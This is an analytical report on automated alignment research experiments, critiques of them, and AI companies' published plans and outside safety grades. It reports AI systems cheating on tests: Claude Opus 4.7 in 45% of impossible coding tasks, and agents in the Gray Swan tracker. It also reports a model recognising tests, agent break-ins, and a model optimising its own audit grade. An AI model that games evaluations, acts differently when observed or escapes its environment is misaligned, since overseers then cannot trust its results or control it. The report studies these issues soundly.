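Leike's plan depended on each generation of AI helping to align the next. Chen and colleagues tried a small version of this with Claude Sonnet 5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. Training on the best set closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. That set contained about 2,400 examples, and Anthropic calls it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure.

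This is an encouraging result, and it addresses the weakness of the April experiment by using a production model. But Sonnet 5 worked directly on improving its Petri grade, so the audit was no longer an independent test. The comparison of efficiency is misleading because production training has to deal with many more problems than the ten the audit covered. The two models were also almost equal in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how a model would supervise a much stronger one. The researchers did not check whether the improvement would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how developers make models more capable.

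### Research without a score

In both Anthropic experiments, agents progressed quickly and cheaply once people had found a way to score the work. Much alignment research lacks such a score. Anthropic, for example, built a test for the recklessness behind Claude Mythos 5's break-ins only after they happened, so an automated researcher would have had no score to improve before then.

Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to judge. They propose training a model to predict new failures from the failures of earlier models and building tools that turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. They also worry that the hardest failures may appear only when an agent works for days. Each experiment would then take much longer than 30 minutes, and alignment research might improve more slowly than capability research, where feedback is easier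 to get.

Anthropic's more ambitious answer is that if agents found a version of weak-to-strong training that worked across many subjects, researchers could use it to train AI systems to judge vaguer tasks, such as planning a research project. In the meantime, many cheap experiments might make up for poor judgement about which ideas are promising. People's main job would then be to design evaluations that agents cannot cheat.

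The most detailed criticism comes from Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at UK AISI, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They argue that AIs doing alignment research could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment even without sabotaging the work. Such an assessment has to estimate how likely the next model is to be secretly pursuing its own aims. Researchers cannot measure this directly, because it would be unacceptable to release a dangerous model to see what it does. They have to judge how much indirect evidence is worth, and people's judgement on this sort of question is systematically unreliable.

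They also point out that separate pieces of evidence may all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a model starts with a 50% chance of being dangerous, and each of ten papers reports a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe. If the papers are independent, the chance of danger falls to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%. If they all rely on the same assumption and are either all right or all wrong, they count as only one paper, and the chance is still one in three. Copies of one AI system share the same training and are likely to share its blind spots. In the August study, Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and checked it for cheating.

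Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human research has these problems too, but they expect AI research to be worse because training on human approval leaves mainly the mistakes that people fail to notice, and because reviewers will have far more to read. They cite signs of this in current models, including Claude Opus 4.7, which tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when Anthropic gave it impossible coding tasks. They concede that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, so their argument is mostly a prediction about harder tasks.

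Their objection to Anthropic's answer is that researchers cannot confirm that training on easy tasks carries over to hard ones unless they can already judge the hard ones. Anthropic's own results lend this some support. April's best method did very well on maths and half as well on code, and the researchers learned this only because both had correct answers to compare with.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. He thinks much alignment research is ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He is less confident about conceptual work, which people may only be able to check by thinking about it, but he expects automated experiments to help improve the systems that do it. A commenter on the essay argues that capability research has an advantage that may remain however much effort goes into alignment.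 Companies can eventually measure capabilities by revenue or factory output, and can recover from a failed attempt, whereas alignment relies on fallible judgement and some mistakes may be permanent.

The results so far fit Carlsmith's view better than a blanket claim that alignment research cannot be automated. Agents can already do useful experimental work, including on a model close to release. But Bowkis and colleagues are right that the experiments leave out the most important step, deciding whether a collection of good results shows that a new model is safe to trust.

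They suggest ways to study that step. Researchers could give agents a research project completed after the agents' training data ends and see whether the agents reach the conclusions that experts later accepted. One team could also have an agent hide errors in a set of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Neither Anthropic experiment included a test of this kind.

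## Other developers' plans and outside grades, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published far more about alignment than their competitors. Several other companies are trying to build superintelligence but have explained little about how they would control it. Outsiders who grade these companies work mostly from public documents, so a company that publishes little tends to score badly whatever it does in private.

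### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

Ilya Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. According to Fortune (2024), his co-founders were Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple.

Safe Superintelligence's plan was a short statement on its website. The company promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" and said it would advance capabilities as fast as possible "while making sure our safety always remains ahead". The statement includes only one of the seven parts of a complete plan, the target.

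SSI has no products to sell, so its safety researchers do not compete with product teams for chips, as the Superalignment team did. But SSI works on safety and capabilities "in tandem", so it still has to divide its compute between the two, and it has not explained how it does so.

In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI was returning to an age of research after five years in which companies had progressed mainly by scaling up, according to 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). He thought more data and compute would still help but would no longer bring leaps like those of the previous decade. He also thought current models generalise much worse than people, and considered this a fundamental weakness. Better generalisation would make models more capable and might also help them keep to their intended goals in unfamiliar situations, which Pachocki considers the hard part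 of alignment.

SSI is nevertheless scaling up. In July 2026, Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reported that Nvidia had taken a substantial stake in SSI and that SSI expected to have ten times as much compute within 12 months. Nvidia agreed to the deal after seeing SSI's confidential research, according to 凤凰网's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026).

In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that SSI might soon present its first product. An investor had said earlier that month that the company planned to release a model in August. SSI does not appear to have released one by early December.

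The verdict on SSI's promise to work only on safe superintelligence is "kept" so far. If SSI sells an ordinary language model first, "changed" would be fairer, because it promised a single product. The verdict on its promise to keep safety ahead of capabilities is "cannot be checked", because SSI published no research in its first two years.

### Meta and xAI

Meta used to argue that open models, which anyone can download and inspect, were safer than closed ones. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in an essay on "personal superintelligence" that the company would have to be careful about what it released openly. He did not explain how Meta would align a superintelligent system.

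Meta's closest thing to a plan is its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which it updated on April 7, 2026. Meta pointed to this document when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, asked companies how they would keep AI with human-level abilities under control. According to the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the update added loss of control to the risks the framework covers and described two scenarios in which important control mechanisms fail. Meta also listed other dangers, such as a model copying itself or acquiring resources on its own, but did not commit to testing for them or preventing them.

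Meta promised to publish a report on the risks of each new frontier model and a specification of how it wants its models to behave, including that they should accept being shut down. Later reports are supposed to measure models against that specification. Outsiders will be able to check whether Meta keeps these promises. But the update that contained them also removed Meta's promise to stop development at its highest risk level.

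Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft risk management framework in February 2025 and a formal version six months later. The framework sets numerical thresholds for a few risks and says that xAI could shut a system down completely until it had found a more targeted response. Reviewers for the Index found no procedure linking the thresholds to release decisions.

On February 2, 2026, SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, confirmed that it was acquiring xAI in a deal that valued xAI at about $250 billion. By July, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter was calling the business SpaceXAI (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #77*). The Institute found no further work on a plan for superhuman AI after the 2025 framework. It also found that xAI had given up its benefit corporation status in May 2024 but continued to claim it in court for another year. This is a reason to be cautious about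 trusting the company's other statements.

### Chinese developers

None of the three Chinese companies in the Index has published a plan for controlling superhuman AI. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, came closest, telling the Institute that it had an internal plan but had not published it because the field was changing quickly and many solutions were uncertain.

Z.ai's other answers were more specific. It said that it logs its staff's use of its models, keeps the logs for at least 30 days, analyses them for abnormal behaviour and can replace suspicious outputs as they appear. It also supported the principle that AI models should reason in ways people can understand. On the same question, OpenAI supported only the narrower principle of avoiding training that encourages models to obscure their reasoning.

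These answers are better than none, but nobody outside Z.ai can check them. The reviewers also objected that Z.ai in effect left existential risk to the government, an approach one reviewer called "complete passivity". Chinese government guidance calls for AI to stay under human control, but it sets only a general direction, without a technical route.

The Institute found no strategy from Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. Both companies and Z.ai have signed a set of Chinese industry safety commitments, but none of the three has published its own framework for meeting them.

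### Who grades the companies, and how

The Institute publishes the Index twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. They used company documents, research papers, press investigations and test results, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; Yi Zeng, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing; and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford.

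The reviewers gave letter grades for whole domains and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The Institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domains. A company could therefore get an F in existential safety, the domain that matters most for superintelligence, and still average 2.5, a C+, if it got a B (3.0) in the other five.

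| Company | Answered the survey | Overall score | Overall grade | Existential safety | Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | 46 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.28 | C | D+ | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 2.01 | C | D | 40 |
| Meta | Yes | 1.32 | D+ | F | 9 |
| Z.ai | Yes | 0.88 | D- | F | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.87 | D- | F | 4 |
| xAI | No | 0.65 | F | F | 0 |
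| DeepSeek | No | 0.47 | F | F | 0 |
| Mistral | No | 0.33 | F | F | 0 |

The Institute chose nine companies, mainly by their models' rankings on a public leaderboard in April 2026, and made sure that North America, Europe and Asia were all represented. Microsoft and SSI were not among them, so neither has a grade.

*AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the previous edition in December 2025. Compared with that edition, Meta's overall grade rose and those of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell. Mistral was new. Existential safety was already the weak point, and *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had received some of the worst grades possible.

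The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places in July. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer, but answering is also one of the indicators and gives the reviewers more to credit. Z.ai scored only 0.01 higher than Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer.

### The grades for controlling superhuman AI

The four indicators in the existential safety domain are whether the company has a credible strategy, whether it monitors and controls the models it uses internally, what technical safety research it publishes, and how it supports outside researchers. The Institute wanted strategies "highly likely to solve the core alignment and control problems" very soon, along with clear criteria for halting. An A also required quantitative safeguards. The Institute found no public plan, from any of the nine companies, that put a limit on the probability of losing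 control.

The reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the three leading companies, which did better than the rest only because of their research and their support for outsiders. The D+ given to Anthropic and OpenAI therefore reflects relevant work, and in the reviewers' view neither company has a complete plan for superintelligence.

That judgement is defensible for OpenAI, whose 2025 principles contain no route to aligned superintelligence. It is harsher on Google DeepMind, which explained in detail in its 2025 paper what its researchers would try and why, but received the lowest grade of the three. The paper sets no deadlines or stopping conditions, so it falls well short of the Institute's standard. But the grade covers so many things that a reader cannot tell how the panel weighed a detailed technical argument against, for example, a mentoring programme.

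Some reviewers also rejected the companies' methods. One argued that interpretability cannot be the main strategy because "detection is not prevention" and because it directs attention to the model's internals instead of the setting in which people use it. Google DeepMind's plan partly meets this objection by including sealed environments and restricted access. Another reviewer thought alignment itself was the wrong priority, because some of the worst harms so far, such as chatbots encouraging suicidal users, came from models that complied too readily. But developers do not intend their chatbots to do that, so on the usual definition these are alignment failures. The objection is stronger for cyberattacks, where an obedient model does what a malicious user wants.

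### Promises to stop

The Institute also compared successive versions of the companies' safety frameworks. Four companies had weakened their promises to pause, including Anthropic, which gave up most of its promise in February 2026.

| Company | Earlier promise | Position when the Institute collected its evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Release only models whose risk, after safeguards, is "medium" or lower | Halt development of a model at the Critical level until safeguards are specified; requirements may change if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Changed |
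| Google DeepMind | In 2024, put further development or deployment on hold | In early 2025, a response "may involve" a hold; since September 2025, no such commitment | Dropped |
| Meta | Stop development at the Critical level and do not release at the High level | Develop or deploy with safeguards | Dropped |

Axios covered the Index under the headline *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). One reviewer thought Anthropic's decision had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The wording of the companies' plans supports a more limited conclusion: Anthropic's promise had been the best known, but the company was following a change that had already begun. OpenAI added its clause about rivals in April 2025, and Google DeepMind removed its last mention of a hold five months before Anthropic acted.

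Within days of each other, Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, provided that well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms they could all verify. Both later slowed some of their work on their own, OpenAI in August and Anthropic in November, too late to affect the July grades.

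### What the Index can detect

The Institute cannot verify companies' claims and assumes that their official reports are true. It acknowledges that it often cannot tell a company with poor safety practices from one that merely discloses little. For this reason, it does not grade how well companies protect their models' weights from theft.

The Institute recorded that OpenAI monitored all its standard internal coding agents with one of its strongest models. That statement may have been accurate, but it did not cover the hacking tests that led to the July OpenAI break-in, and a reader of the public documents would not have known about the gap.

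In the survey, OpenAI admitted that its staff were already using its latest model widely before outside testers had finished examining it. The Institute advised the company to evaluate the risks of internal use before it begins. OpenAI also told the Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify an outside authority if a model exceeded the company's limit for unacceptable risk.

The panel's opinions affect the results too. Some reviewers lead campaigning organisations, and one indicator gives credit for endorsing a statement supporting a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. A company can have good reasons to disagree with that policy and still do careful safety work. The indicator is one of ten in its domain, so its effect on the overall grade is probably small.

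### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) takes a narrower approach and compares companies with their own promises. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, seven of which signed in July and eight in September. The paper groups the commitments under three duties: making products safe before release, securing the models and earning the public's trust. The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations covered the same issues.

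Anyone scoring these promises first has to decide which models they cover. The July version applied to models more powerful than the industry's frontier at the time, and the September version to models more powerful than the company's own best. Suppose the industry's best model scores 100 and a smaller company's best scores 60. If the smaller company then releases a model that scores 80, the September wording covers it and the July wording doesn't, so the same behavior could break one promise and not the other.

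Like the Index, the study relies on what companies have made public. This works well for promises to publish something, because a missing report is good evidence that the company did not keep its word. It works much less well for promises about security. A company that protects its models carefully may say little about how, to avoid helping attackers, so its public record could look the same as that of a company that does nothing. A low score on a security promise means outsiders have no evidence that the company kept it, but this does not establish that the company broke it. The lack of evidence is still a failure if the promise was meant to earn trust.

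### Testing the models themselves

Another way to compare companies is to test their models instead of reading their documents. In December 2026, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported on a new public tracker that does this for models working as agents. Models with downloadable weights did worst.

For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), the security company Gray Swan measured how often agents cheated in 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7, from the former xAI. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated 8.0% of the time and its Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%, a difference that a single grade for the company would hide.

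These tests don't depend on what a company chooses to disclose. But they measure only the behaviour the scenarios provoke, and a model may recognise them as tests, as the earlier GPT-6 Astra often did. They also don't show whether a company has a plan for models that do not exist yet.

### Staff, papers, money and compute

The Institute asked each company how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety, such as blocking harmful requests. OpenAI listed eight areas of work but no headcounts, and Anthropic and Meta named teams. None of these answers is enough to calculate the share of a company's staff who work on alignment. SSI would presumably count all its staff, but the only public figure is the 33 people who listed it as their employer on LinkedIn in July 2026.

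Counts of published research are more complete. The nine companies published 127 papers relevant to extreme risks between 2023 and May 2026, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI account for 114 of them, or 90%. Anthropic's output rose from 7 papers in 2023 to 20 in 2025. Google DeepMind's fell from 13 to 9 over the same period, but it published 7 in the first five months of 2026.

The trend is less certain than the totals, because the Institute took over the list from another researcher after July 2025 and may have chosen papers differently. The count also weighs minor and major papers equally and leaves out work that companies keep private. Still, xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral have published no papers in more than three years, which leaves outsiders nothing to examine.

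Some companies fund outside research. OpenAI gave $7.5 million in February 2026 to the Alignment Project, a fund that UK AISI created for independent researchers. Google DeepMind runs a safety research fund that the Index puts at $5 million to $15 million a year. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion, but it divides this between curing diseases and "AI resilience", which includes independent testing and industry standards as well as safety research. It has not said how much will go to alignment.

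The Institute found no such funding from Meta, xAI, Mistral or the Chinese companies. Several of them help outside researchers by releasing their models' weights, and DeepSeek also publishes versions saved during training, which researchers can use to study how a model's behaviour develops. Open weights also let anyone train the safeguards out of a model, which can make misuse easier.

The share of a company's compute that goes to alignment research would be the best indicator of its priorities, but the Institute did not ask for it in its survey. OpenAI's 20% pledge was a promise and does not show how much compute the company actually used for this research.
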